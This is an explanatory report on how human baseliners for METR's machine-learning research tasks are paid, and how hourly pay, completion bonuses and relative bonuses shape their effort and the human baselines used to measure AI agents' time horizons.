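# Pay, bonuses and effort of human baseliners on machine-learning research tasks

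## Who baseliners are and how they are paid

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people perform a task, which an evaluator compares with an AI system's performance. Baseliners are the people the evaluator recruits to attempt the task. Machine-learning research tasks can take a whole working day, and the baseliners are mostly professional engineers and researchers working for pay on short contracts. What the contract rewards affects how hard they try, which in turn affects the standard the AI system has to meet.

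Evaluators need human baselines because the raw score of an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the output and choose its next step, often means little by itself. One task in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, is to write a program that computes running totals on a graphics processor. The score is the logarithm of the time the program takes on a hundred billion random inputs. Nobody can tell whether a score is good without knowing what a competent person achieves in the same number of hours. The recruiting company Mercor says in its undated job advert *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks* that it is hiring baseliners because their results help to interpret how agents perform. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, likewise expects its research engineers to validate evaluations by analysing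 how baseliners perform.

The human baseline also matters outside research. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that many leading AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on the measured capabilities of their systems. When such a measurement rests on the claim that an AI system performs as well as the human baseline, an error in measuring human performance matters as much as an error in measuring the system's.

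### The tasks and the people who attempt them

Kwa and colleagues at METR published their paper in March 2025 and later revised it as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It uses about 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven open-ended research problems of eight hours each, although the paper's description of the baselines gives the number as six. The rest are single steps that take a few seconds, such as identifying the file most likely to contain a password.

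One of the eight-hour tasks starts from a working Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The baseliner has to speed it up by writing custom CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run many calculations at once on an Nvidia graphics processor. The target is a thirtyfold speed-up with all the program's functions kept. This requires reading unfamiliar code, finding the slow parts, rewriting them for the graphics processor and checking that the results still agree with the old ones.

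The RE-Bench tasks are closer to research. In one, the baseliner receives a language model with a scrambled table of word representations and tries to recover as much of its performance as possible. In another, the baseliner predicts the best balance between model size and training steps for a training run at least fifty times larger than any experiment allowed. A program scores every task.

Most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and the software engineers have somewhat more than the machine-learning specialists. METR's own employees attempted the very short tasks, and outside contractors attempted the rest. On HCAST, baseliners work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues count more than 800 human attempts,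 totaling 2,529 hours. HCAST and RE-Bench account for 558 of these attempts, and 286 of those 558 succeeded.

METR judges applicants by their work on a sample task and does not insist on formal credentials, according to its recruiting notice *Contractor Software Engineers*. Mercor's advert, as copied on the job board aitrainer.work, asks for at least three years of machine-learning experience and expertise in at least one field such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. Mercor applicants who pass a work trial commit to 20 hours a week on open-ended problems, with a fixed budget of time and computing power.

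### Forms of payment

Baseliners receive base pay per hour or per task, whatever their result. A completion bonus is extra pay for finishing a task successfully. A relative bonus is extra pay for being the fastest or highest-scoring of several baseliners. Both are types of score-linked bonus, which is any extra pay that depends on the measured result.

In its notice, METR offers $100 an hour plus bonuses. Kwa and colleagues report that baseliners on METR's HCAST tasks could earn one bonus for success and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. They write that the incentives on RE-Bench were the same, although the instructions differed.

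Experiments on how people make decisions with the help of AI use similar schemes on a much smaller scale. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers from that field, all with participants from online job platforms. In one experiment, participants received $1 for taking part and another $5 if more than 65 percent of their answers were right. Another gave a relative bonus to the two people who had made the most virtual money. Some schemes include a penalty, for instance when participants gain five cents for a correct final prediction and lose two cents for a wrong one. Others involve chance, as when the experimenter picks one answer at random and pays $1 if it is correct. The review also uses the label "completion-based" for a fixed sum paid for completing an extra item, such as an optional survey, regardless of the answers, whereas a completion bonus as defined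 above requires success.

A baseline task is usually low-stakes, meaning that its result has little consequence for the baseliner beyond the payment, even if the pay is high. Eight hours at METR's rate come to $800 before any bonus, but the contractor will never have to use the faster trading program, and no colleague will depend on it. An engineer who does the same job carelessly at a trading firm may have to repair the fault later or may lose a promotion. Kaur and colleagues point out that in paid studies, money can replace the perceived importance of the decision as the main motive. If it does, a flat hourly rate gives a baseliner little reason to keep working through a frustrating sixth hour, apart from professional pride or interest in the problem.

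### Effort, skill and familiarity

Effort is the time, attention and persistence a person puts into a task. Skill is their ability at that kind of work, and familiarity is their knowledge of the particular task, including its code and tools. A lack of any of the three can slow a person down.

Kwa and colleagues timed two people on a real problem from one of METR's code repositories. A maintainer of the repository solved it in 5 minutes, while a contract baseliner took 81. Reviewers gave both solutions full marks. Three contractors could have the same entry in the data, a success in 81 minutes, for different reasons. One might be an excellent programmer who works without pause but spends over an hour finding her way around unfamiliar code. Another might have used the repository for months and also work steadily, but program slowly and have to look up each command. The third might have the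 skill and knowledge to finish in 5 minutes but, with no reason to hurry, read the news while the clock runs.

Familiarity and specific knowledge seem to explain much of the gap between the contractors and the maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster on the problems both groups attempted. One problem only required writing simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers finished it in about five minutes, while a baseliner took 93 minutes and earned three quarters of the marks. Kwa and colleagues observed that baseliners often did not know the tools being used, such as DVC, which tracks versions of data. The comparison covers only a handful of problems from a single organisation, so the ratio may be different elsewhere.

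The team also watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the tasks, they spent more than a quarter of the time recalling relevant information, such as how to set up a certain kind of network connection. Careful workers spend time this way as readily as idle ones, and a total time does not distinguish it from time lost to boredom. METR's baseliners probably have more skill than the average software engineer, which shortens their times, but they know less about the code than an employee would, which lengthens them.

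Early quitting and attrition are easier to see than a slow pace. Early quitting is giving up on a task before the time limit, or submitting a quick guess to end it. Attrition is leaving a study before completing the agreed work. Neither proves low effort, since people also stop when a task is too hard for them.

### Two kinds of measurement

METR ran HCAST as timed-to-finish tasks, in which the evaluator sets a target and measures how long a person takes to reach it. It ran RE-Bench as fixed-time tasks, in which the evaluator sets the number of hours and measures the score.

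HCAST baseliners worked towards a target score. Kwa and colleagues discarded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary mean is five, so a single very slow attempt affects the result less. The team chose the geometric mean because human times on a task have a long tail of slow attempts but are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted AI models' success better than the ordinary mean did. For 21 HCAST tasks without a usable baseline time, the team estimated the duration themselves.

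For RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours and instructions to get the best score they could. Every task counts as eight hours long. Kwa and colleagues count an AI agent as successful on a task if it reaches the mean score of the baseliners who worked for between seven and nine hours. The baseliners could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than unaided people would have achieved.

The time horizon of an AI system combines both sets of results into a single number. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour.

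To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues fit this equation to the agent's successes and failures:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's time horizon. The number β describes how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, as the definition requires.

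Baseliners' effort affects the calculation differently for HCAST and RE-Bench. On an HCAST task, a baseliner who works slowly but finishes increases t. On a RE-Bench task, t is fixed at eight hours, so a baseliner who works slowly gets a lower score instead, which reduces the score an agent needs to succeed.

### What studies disclose about pay

Readers need to know the terms of payment to judge the effort behind a human result, but AI researchers often leave them out. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to identify AAAI papers from 2021 to 2023 and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2022 that collected new data from people. Of these papers, 24.6 percent reported that participants received compensation (33.6 percent at NeurIPS and 19.5 percent at AAAI). McKee calls the assessment exploratory.

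Manual reviews of language research show a similar pattern. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by AI. Of these, 29 percent gave any payment information, however slight, while 85 percent gave the number of texts judged and 77 percent the number of judges. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) found that 122 of 703 papers that used online workers, or 17 percent, discussed payment. Many papers in that count focused more on the cost of building a dataset and gave the price per task or in total but not the hourly earnings, so readers can't tell how well workers were paid for their time.

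The difference between 17 and 29 percent does not establish a trend, because the counts cover different kinds of paper and apply different tests. The figures are also indirect evidence about baseliners, since most of the people behind them labelled data, judged texts or took part in experiments, and few if any spent a day on a research problem. A researcher who hires six engineers for eight hours each may be more willing to describe the contract than one who buys thousands of short judgements. Still, the reporting norms at these conferences are the ones that many researchers who run baseline studies know.

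Researchers who describe payment commonly combine base pay with a bonus. Of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, 88 describe some part of a payment scheme. Of those 88, 47 mention both base pay and a bonus, and 5 mention only a bonus. The review gives 41 papers with base pay alone, but this is inconsistent with the other figures, since the three groups would add up to 93. Its totals of 83 papers that mention base pay and 52 that mention a bonus imply that 36 mention base pay alone.

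METR's combination of hourly pay and bonuses is thus ordinary for that field, though the sums are far larger and the work far longer. The most common bonuses in the review depend on performance, usually the accuracy of the answers. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb and gave no explanation. Only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how the incentives may have affected the results.

Even fewer studies, 5 of the 97, discuss how the researchers explained the payment to participants. In one of them, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus for thorough work, then paid everyone the bonus. A bonus can influence effort only through what participants believe about it while working, so the amounts paid in that study would have misled a reader about the incentive.

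## What each form of pay rewards

METR's recruiting notice gives its payment terms in enough detail to calculate what a baseliner gains by hurrying, persisting or giving up. The notice is undated but probably comes from around the start of 2025, because METR mentions having evaluated o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and asks contractors to finish at least 16 hours of work before the end of January.

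### METR's terms

METR pays applicants for their assessment task, which it expects to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours. After that, the contractor can earn three kinds of payment:

- Base pay is $100 an hour. METR may pay more to people with substantial experience or skill.
- The completion bonus is $50 multiplied by the average number of hours that baseliners take to finish the task. Everyone who succeeds receives it.
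- The relative bonus is $100 multiplied by the same average. It goes to the person who succeeds in the shortest time or, on tasks with a continuous score, to the person with the highest score. If nobody succeeds, METR divides it evenly among the baseliners.

Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and seven hours. The average is four hours, so the completion bonus is $200 and the relative bonus is $400. The fastest person earns $200 in base pay plus both bonuses, a total of $800, or $400 an hour. The second earns $500, about $167 an hour. The slowest earns $900, the largest total, but only about $129 an hour, the lowest rate. Fast work therefore suits a contractor who can start another task straight away, while one with nothing else to do may earn more by working slowly.

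Nobody knows the average time until everyone has finished, so baseliners must guess the size of both bonuses while they work. If the average includes a baseliner's own time, working slowly slightly raises the completion bonus. With three baseliners, an extra hour from one adds 20 minutes to the average and about $17 to the completion bonus.

METR had recently raised its pay when it published the notice, so these rates don't apply to all its earlier baselines. Replying to the online post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of METR's time horizon paper put spending on baselines at over $150,000. At $100 an hour, the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the paper would have cost about $253,000 before any bonus, which suggests that earlier pay was lower. The comparison is rough, because "over $150,000" sets no upper limit and METR's own employees did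 some of the work.

METR uses the result of the assessment task to decide whether to offer an applicant more work, so applicants probably try harder on it than on the baselines that follow. A good result is therefore better evidence of skill than of how hard the person will work on later tasks.

### Hourly pay

A baseliner who receives only base pay has no monetary reason to hurry, because slow hours pay as much as fast ones and finishing early ends the payments unless another task follows. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) argues that a wage for time worked is the best arrangement when the employer can observe effort cheaply and reliably, partly because it protects the worker from bad luck. When effort is difficult to observe, the paper argues, such wages "invite shirking".

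Baseliners can stop the clock for breaks whenever they like, and METR expects them to work swiftly the rest of the time. Its screen recordings show when someone opens a news site, but they are much less useful for telling whether a person who has looked at the same code for ten minutes is working out a solution or has stopped thinking about it.

People on flat pay usually still make some effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, assume that people may enjoy work up to a limit and need extra pay only to go beyond it. Below that limit, workers on a fixed wage don't mind how they divide their attention among tasks, so they will follow the employer's wishes.

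If that assumption holds for baseliners, instructions can partly replace a bonus. METR asks people to complete tasks as quickly as possible, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An engineer who enjoys the problem may comply for no extra money, and the METR employee who wrote the recruiting notice calls the tasks "often pretty fun". How long the enjoyment lasts will vary by person and task, and it may fade after an afternoon of failed attempts to make a program faster.

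### Completion bonuses

A completion bonus gives the baseliner a reason to reach the target score but not to exceed it. Lazear and Rosen consider a similar contract, which pays one amount for output below a fixed standard and a higher amount for output above it. They find that this contract can lead risk-neutral workers, who care only about their average earnings, to work as hard as they would if paid per unit of output, but the employer has to match the size of the extra payment to the difficulty of the standard.

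METR's formula does this only roughly. It compensates for length, since a task that takes twice as long pays twice the bonus. But two tasks with the same average completion time pay the same bonus even if 90 percent of baseliners succeed at one and 20 percent at the other. If that average is four hours, the completion bonus has an expected value of $180 on the easier task and $40 on the harder one, so baseliners have the least money at stake on the tasks where it is hardest to persist.

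The effect also changes during an attempt. Someone with a nearly working solution may earn $200 from another half hour of effort, but the same half hour only slightly improves the chances of someone who still has no workable approach after three hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom study a different problem, in which a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking well. Another example is building work on a home, where the owner can easily see whether the builder finishes on time but finds it harder to measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

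In their model, the builder gives attention t₁ to the unmeasured part of the job and t₂ to the measured part. The personal cost of the work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so a builder who wants to earn as much as possible for a given effort puts each extra minute where it earns more. If the employer pays only for the measured part, t₁ falls to zero. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract in the model is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

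Baseline tasks avoid the worst of this problem, because the score is most of what the evaluator wants. An untidy program that passes the tests counts as a success whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. But evaluators also benefit when baseliners report confusing instructions or faults in the task, and METR's bonuses don't pay for the time it takes to write a careful report.

### Relative bonuses

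On timed-to-finish tasks, the relative bonus is the only part of METR's contract that pays directly for speed. METR could instead pay a bonus for beating a fixed time, but it would first need to know how long the task should take, and it hires baseliners to find that out.

Lazear and Rosen show that a contest cancels out anything that affects all contestants equally, such as a task that turns out to be harder than expected. If σₛ² is the variance in results from these shared causes and σᵢ² is the variance from each person's own luck, payment by individual result exposes the worker to a variance of σₛ² + σᵢ², while a contest between two people depends on 2σᵢ². The contest therefore involves less chance when shared causes add more variance than individual luck.

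Their main model has two contestants, j and k. Each chooses an average level of output, μ, and luck then raises or lowers the actual result. The winner receives W₁ and the loser W₂. Contestant j chooses the level at which a little more output costs as much as it brings in:

(W₁ − W₂) · g(μⱼ − μₖ) = C′(μⱼ)

C′ is the cost of raising average output by one more unit. The function g is the probability density of the difference in luck between the contestants, and here it gives the amount by which one more unit of output raises j's chance of winning the larger prize. The left side is therefore the difference between the prizes multiplied by that increase.

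Effort therefore depends on the difference between the prizes, while their overall level affects only whether people enter the contest. METR's contract gives base pay to winners and losers alike, so in this model $100 an hour attracts engineers but doesn't make them try harder once they have started. The $400 relative bonus on a four-hour task is what motivates them to beat one another.

Effort also depends on how close the contest is. If luck follows a normal distribution, extra effort raises a baseliner's chance of winning most when the contestants are evenly matched. This gain falls to 61 percent of its highest value when the gap between them is one standard deviation of the difference in luck, and to 14 percent when the gap is two standard deviations. The drop is the same for the baseliner who is behind and the one who is ahead, who will probably win anyway.

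Lazear and Rosen designed the model for whole careers, in which people invest in their skills early and compete for promotion later. Contestants commit in advance, without knowing their opponent, so nobody can fall behind halfway through and give up. A METR baseliner can give up halfway but has to guess who is ahead, since METR mentions no running comparison in its notice. Someone in the fifth hour of a task may assume that the relative bonus is lost even though everyone else is slower, and that belief is enough to remove the incentive.

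The spread of ability among baseliners matters for the same reason. Lazear and Rosen find that strong and weak contestants do not sort themselves into separate contests, because everyone prefers to compete where the best people and larger prizes are. Employers therefore have to select people by other evidence, such as past performance. METR uses an assessment task for this kind of selection, which should make the contests closer if the task works. Lazear and Rosen also show that when everyone knows who is stronger, giving the weaker contestant a head start can restore the incentive to work.

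A relative bonus may also lead people to check their work less. Suppose another half hour of testing on a four-hour task would raise a baseliner's chance of success by ten percentage points, adding $20 to their expected completion bonus. If the delay lowers their chance of being fastest by more than five points, they lose more than $20 in expected relative bonus, so submitting at once pays better. Base pay for the half hour makes no difference if they can spend that time on another task.

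On fixed-time tasks the bonus goes to the highest score, so working faster helps only by leaving time for more improvements. Second place pays the same as last place. A baseliner with a middling score and two hours left therefore loses no relative bonus by trying an approach that will probably fail but might win. If the baseliner doesn't keep a copy of the earlier solution, a failed attempt lowers the average human score, which Kwa and colleagues use as the standard for AI agents on RE-Bench.

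### When quitting pays

A baseliner who is making slow progress can stay with the task or leave it for another. Suppose a contractor can choose from many tasks with an average length of four hours, so that the bonuses are again $200 and $400. On a fresh task, the contractor has a 60 percent chance of success and a 25 percent chance of being the fastest, which is close to what each of four equally good baseliners would have. The expected earnings per hour are:

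100 + (0.6 × 200 + 0.25 × 400) / 4 = 100 + (120 + 100) / 4 = $155

Now suppose the contractor is partway through a task and can no longer be the fastest. Finishing would take two more hours, with a 50 percent chance of success. The hours already worked don't affect the choice, because METR pays for them either way. Each remaining hour is worth:

100 + (0.5 × 200) / 2 = $150

Leaving therefore pays $5 an hour more than staying, a small difference that adds up over the hours of work left. To make staying worthwhile, the contractor needs a 27.5 percent chance of success with one hour left, 55 percent with two and 82.5 percent with three. With four hours left, leaving pays more even if success is certain.

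The relative bonus is responsible for this result, as the same decision under other contracts shows:

| Contract | Fresh task, per hour | Staying, per hour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay only | $100 | $100 | No difference |
| Base pay and completion bonus | $130 | $150 | Stay |
| Base pay and both bonuses | $155 | $150 | Leave |
| Base pay and both bonuses, doubled | $210 | $200 | Leave |

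The relative bonus adds $25 an hour to the value of a fresh task and nothing to one where the contractor can no longer win it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe how an employer can encourage work on one task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. Here the competing task comes from the same employer and has the same bonuses, so doubling both bonuses makes leaving more attractive and increases the fresh task's advantage from $5 to $10 an hour. Doubling only the completion bonus makes staying the better choice, at $200 an hour against $185 for a fresh task.

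These figures assume that METR pays the hourly rate for failed attempts. METR doesn't make the rate conditional on success in its notice, but it doesn't discuss failed attempts separately either. If it paid nothing for failure, someone who left three hours into the task would lose $300. Staying would give them a 50 percent chance of $700 (five hours' base pay plus the completion bonus), or an average of $175 for each remaining hour. A new task would average $115 an hour, so the contractor should stay.

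The calculation also assumes that the contractor works on the fresh task for the full four hours even if the attempt fails, but the contractor could leave that task too. Suppose one hour is enough to tell whether an attempt will succeed, and the contractor drops the task if it won't. An attempt then takes 2.8 hours on average (four hours in 60 percent of cases and one hour in the other 40), and the expected bonuses of $220 bring the value of a fresh task to about $179 an hour. A contractor who reasons this way will try many tasks briefly and finish only the promising ones.

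A real baseliner might stay on a task for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as a dislike of leaving a problem unsolved or a worry that METR will stop offering work to contractors who often give up. Baseliners also can't estimate these probabilities to within a few points, so a difference of $5 an hour would probably not decide whether they stay. The calculation is better evidence of the direction of the incentive than of how many people follow it. The HCAST contributor's post also describes METR's baseliners as "allowed/incentivized" to drop tasks on which they were making no progress.

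The incentive to leave disappears when tasks are scarce. If a contractor has to wait unpaid before each new task, the $620 from that task is spread over the wait as well as the four hours of work. An eight-minute wait reduces the task's value to $150 an hour, the same as staying, and an hour's wait reduces it to $124. If METR has no other task to offer, the contractor has to compare staying with whatever else they could do with the time. Someone whose other work pays $80 an hour earns more by staying, even with no chance of success, because the base pay continues as long as the clock runs. A shortage of tasks therefore replaces the incentive to give up early with an incentive to work slowly and persist with hopeless attempts. The notice doesn't show how many tasks a contractor could choose from.

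The rule for tasks that nobody completes has little effect on most of these decisions. If four baseliners each have a 60 percent chance of succeeding, all four fail about 2.6 percent of the time, and each then receives $100. This adds about 64 cents an hour to the value of a fresh task. The rule matters more on a very hard task. If each person has a 10 percent chance, all four fail about 66 percent of the time, so the rule is worth roughly $66 to each. It makes hard tasks less costly to accept, but baseliners receive the same amount whether they fail after two hours or eight. METR doesn't explain in the notice whether someone who leaves after ten minutes would also receive a share.

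### Payment for reported hours

METR also paid outside authors to write tasks, on terms that rewarded long completion times. METR's *Introduction* to its guide for task developers offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task. METR's *Bounty*, an earlier announcement, set the price at three times the estimated cost of hiring a person to do the task. In METR's example, a ten-hour task for an engineer earning $100 an hour would bring $3,000, or up to $4,500 if the task was especially useful. METR stopped accepting new submissions in November 2024.

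Each task author usually had to find someone else to test the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* called for a tester who was fairly skilled in the field and knew nothing about the solution beyond what the instructions contained. Testers timed themselves, stopping the clock for breaks and while long programs ran. METR asked them to work at a normal pace, log their progress regularly, such as every 30 minutes, and save versions of their code. It also encouraged them to use AI tools to finish faster. The author and the tester could divide the bounty however they liked.

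The HCAST contributor worked under an arrangement of this kind. No baseliner completed the contributor's task, so METR's main evidence of how long it took was the hours the tester reported. The contributor had recruited and managed the tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor claims to have been completely honest and trusts the tester, but remains uneasy about the incentive to exaggerate.

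At $300 an hour, one extra reported hour would bring each of the pair $150 if they split it equally. A METR baseliner on the later terms earns $100 in base pay for an extra hour and risks losing the relative bonus. The tester could also report an hour without working it, whereas a baseliner works while METR records the screen. The logs and saved versions of the code give METR some protection against invented hours, but they are less useful against a tester who works slowly and records every hour accurately.

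If METR accepted an inflated time, it would overstate the time horizon of an AI agent that completed the task. The contributor's post gives a reason to doubt even honest estimates. METR's data lists the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours.

The contributor repeated the analysis without such estimates, and the published trend hardly changed. METR may have corrected the estimates well. Another possible reason is that most of the tasks with estimated times were so hard that no AI system completed them, so an error of several hours made little difference to the fitted curves. The contributor warned that this second reason may not hold for later systems. The best model in Kwa and colleagues' paper, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements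 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR still uses expert estimates or testers' times for some tasks without reliable human baselines, and errors in those times matter more now that AI agents can complete much longer tasks.

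## Whether more money produces more effort and better results

A bonus improves a human baseline only if it makes baseliners try harder and if trying harder improves their results. If B is the bonus, e is effort and R is the result, the effect of one more dollar is a product:

dR/dB = (dR/de) · (de/dB)

Here de/dB is the extra effort from another dollar of bonus, and dR/de is the improvement in results from another unit of effort. If either is zero, a larger bonus won't improve results through effort. Economists and psychologists have measured both, usually with students on tasks that take a few minutes. Fewer experiments have involved programmers.

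### Very large bonuses for reasoning problems

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave short reasoning problems to 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The students first answered one type of problem without a bonus. For a second type, the researchers randomly assigned each student a maximum bonus for correct answers of either $1.30, a usual amount in laboratory experiments, or $130, more than the typical student's monthly income. Adjusted for local prices, these sums correspond to about $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States.

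In one problem, 1 percent of women screened for breast cancer have it. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. Students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, and they earned the bonus if their estimate was within two percentage points of the correct answer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The answer is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 7.8 percent. People usually guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is.

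Students spent about 40 percent longer on problems with a $130 bonus than on problems with a $1.30 bonus, and the increase was similar across all six types of problem. They spent almost the same time with the $1.30 bonus as with no bonus, but this comparison is weaker because every student did the problems without a bonus first.

The extra time barely improved the answers. On five of the six problem types, error rates did not differ significantly between the two bonuses, and the sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the problem. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Scores rose by about 0.20 standard deviations on the sixth type, the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting but wrong first answers. That is enough to move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile if scores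 are normally distributed.

These results surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students who knew the field to predict the outcome. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by 25 percent over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25 percent over the small one.

Enke and colleagues suggest that a large bonus stops people from relying on their first intuition but doesn't give them a method they lack. This fits the finding that, among students with the same bonus, those who spent longer did only slightly better. Students with the large bonus were also no more confident in their answers, so they may have realised that the extra time hadn't helped.

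The experiment is weak evidence that baseliners' extra effort would be wasted, because a baseliner with eight hours can do more with that effort than these students could. Someone who has never written a CUDA kernel can read the documentation, try an example and measure whether it runs faster, while a student who doesn't know how to combine the two error rates in the screening problem can only think about it for longer. The experiment's result on effort is more relevant, because it shows that a small bonus can fail to change behaviour at all.

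### Tasks on which effort helps

The effect of a bonus varies greatly between tasks. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that compared different levels of performance-based pay, and most often found no change in average performance. When bonuses improved performance, it was mostly on tasks that needed attention or persistence, such as memorising a list or doing clerical work after it had become boring.

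Camerer and Hogarth explain the pattern by comparing effort to labour and a person's knowledge and methods to capital. To find the cheapest route through a network of stops, one person might list every route and add up the costs, which takes a lot of labour. Another might know dynamic programming, a method that here means working backwards from the destination, and reach the same answer with little effort. A bonus can get the first person to list more routes within minutes, but people usually take days or years to learn a new method.

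In one experiment in the review, by Awasthi and Pratt, paying people $2.42 for each correct judgement increased their effort more than it improved their results. The average time they spent rose 36 percent, from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes, but the share who made errors fell only from 46 to 41 percent. The payment helped most among people who scored highly on a test of perceptual skill.

In the second, Libby and Lipe asked people to study 28 controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a company. Some received a flat $2. Others received 10 cents for each control they remembered, plus $5 if they were among the top five. The bonus group worked about three minutes longer. When recalling the controls unaided, they remembered 12.0 on average, 22 percent more than the flat-pay group's 9.8. When they only had to recognise the controls in a longer list, the difference was small, at 16.3 against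 15.8.

Other researchers measured effort by pupil width, since pupils widen slightly when people concentrate. Kahneman and Peavler offered people either one cent or five cents for remembering a noun paired with a digit. Pupils widened more for five cents, and people remembered 55 percent of the five-cent nouns and 18 percent of the one-cent nouns. The same people seem to have faced both amounts, so they may have remembered some of the five-cent nouns by neglecting the one-cent ones. In an earlier experiment with an easier memory task, a higher payment also widened people's pupils but did not improve their accuracy, because they already got 88 percent right for the low payment.

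In the 74 experiments Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, introducing a small performance-based payment often improved results, whereas raising an existing one more often made no difference. METR's $100 an hour counts as no incentive in their classification, because baseliners receive it whatever they achieve. The findings therefore suggest that adding a completion bonus to that wage is more likely to improve results than doubling METR's present bonuses.

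Camerer and Hogarth also summarise two more systematic reviews. Bonner, Young and Hastie compared five forms of payment, including quotas, which resemble completion bonuses, and tournaments, which resemble relative bonuses. They found little systematic difference between the forms. The type of task mattered more. Bonuses frequently helped with clerical work and spotting typing errors, helped less reliably with memory and judgement, and had essentially no positive effect on problem-solving. Jenkins and colleagues combined 47 studies from applied psychology. Most of the 41 studies that measured quantity of work found a significant increase with higher pay, whereas the six that measured quality found weak effects.

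Bonuses might improve machine-learning research despite these reviews' findings on problem-solving, which makes up most of the work. The problem-solving experiments used short puzzles, and Jenkins and colleagues found that simple laboratory tasks understate the effect of pay compared with more realistic simulations and workplace studies. An engineer on an eight-hour task also spends hours on work that needs persistence more than insight, such as finding bugs, rerunning programs and comparing settings.

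A few experiments found that bonuses made results worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours and gave them a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66 percent right. Those who earned 10 cents a prediction tended to use their own judgement instead and got 63 percent right. In two other studies, people who were paid for the answer took longer to solve puzzles that required an unusual idea. Camerer and Hogarth think the paid participants tried harder but in the wrong way, though they warn that many of the negative findings have methodological problems and need replication.

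Camerer and Hogarth note in their abstract that higher pay usually reduces the variation in people's results, even when the average stays the same. This could help an evaluator who can afford only a few baseliners per task, since the average of three or four results is more reliable when they vary less.

Camerer and Hogarth's review covers only studies they already knew about and all suitable articles from four economics journals over nine years. They counted results without combining them statistically. Small experiments often miss real effects, so such a count probably overstates how often bonuses make no difference.

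School tests are closer to baselining in one respect, because pupils may know the material but have little reason to try. According to Enke and colleagues, payments for performance on standardised and academic tests had mixed or small positive effects. Where scores improved, the gain was about 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 56th. Pupils can't learn much during a timed test, so they can raise their scores only by working more carefully or leaving fewer questions unanswered. A baseliner has more room to improve over eight hours, but is also more likely to be trying already.

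### A ten-day programming contest

The experiment closest to baselining took place on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write software for clients. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, assigned more than 1,000 TopCoder members to virtual rooms of 20 people. Over ten days, everyone worked on the same problem, writing a program to choose the contents of the medical kit for NASA's space missions. As in RE-Bench, each program received a score for how good it was and could always be improved.

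The 20 people in each room competed either individually or in four teams of five. The researchers offered a $1,000 prize in 24 rooms, half individual and half team-based, and no prize in the rest. In the individual rooms with a prize, the winner received $500 and the next four people received $200, $125, $100 and $75. Contestants could see their rivals' names, skill ratings and current scores throughout the contest, unlike METR's baseliners, who have to guess how others are doing.

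The researchers also tested whether people work harder under an arrangement they like. They ranked everyone by skill, paired neighbours in the ranking and randomly placed one member of each pair in a "sorted" group, whose members chose whether to compete alone or in a team. The other member of each pair got the same arrangement without being asked. The two groups therefore had nearly identical skills but differed in how many people liked their arrangement.

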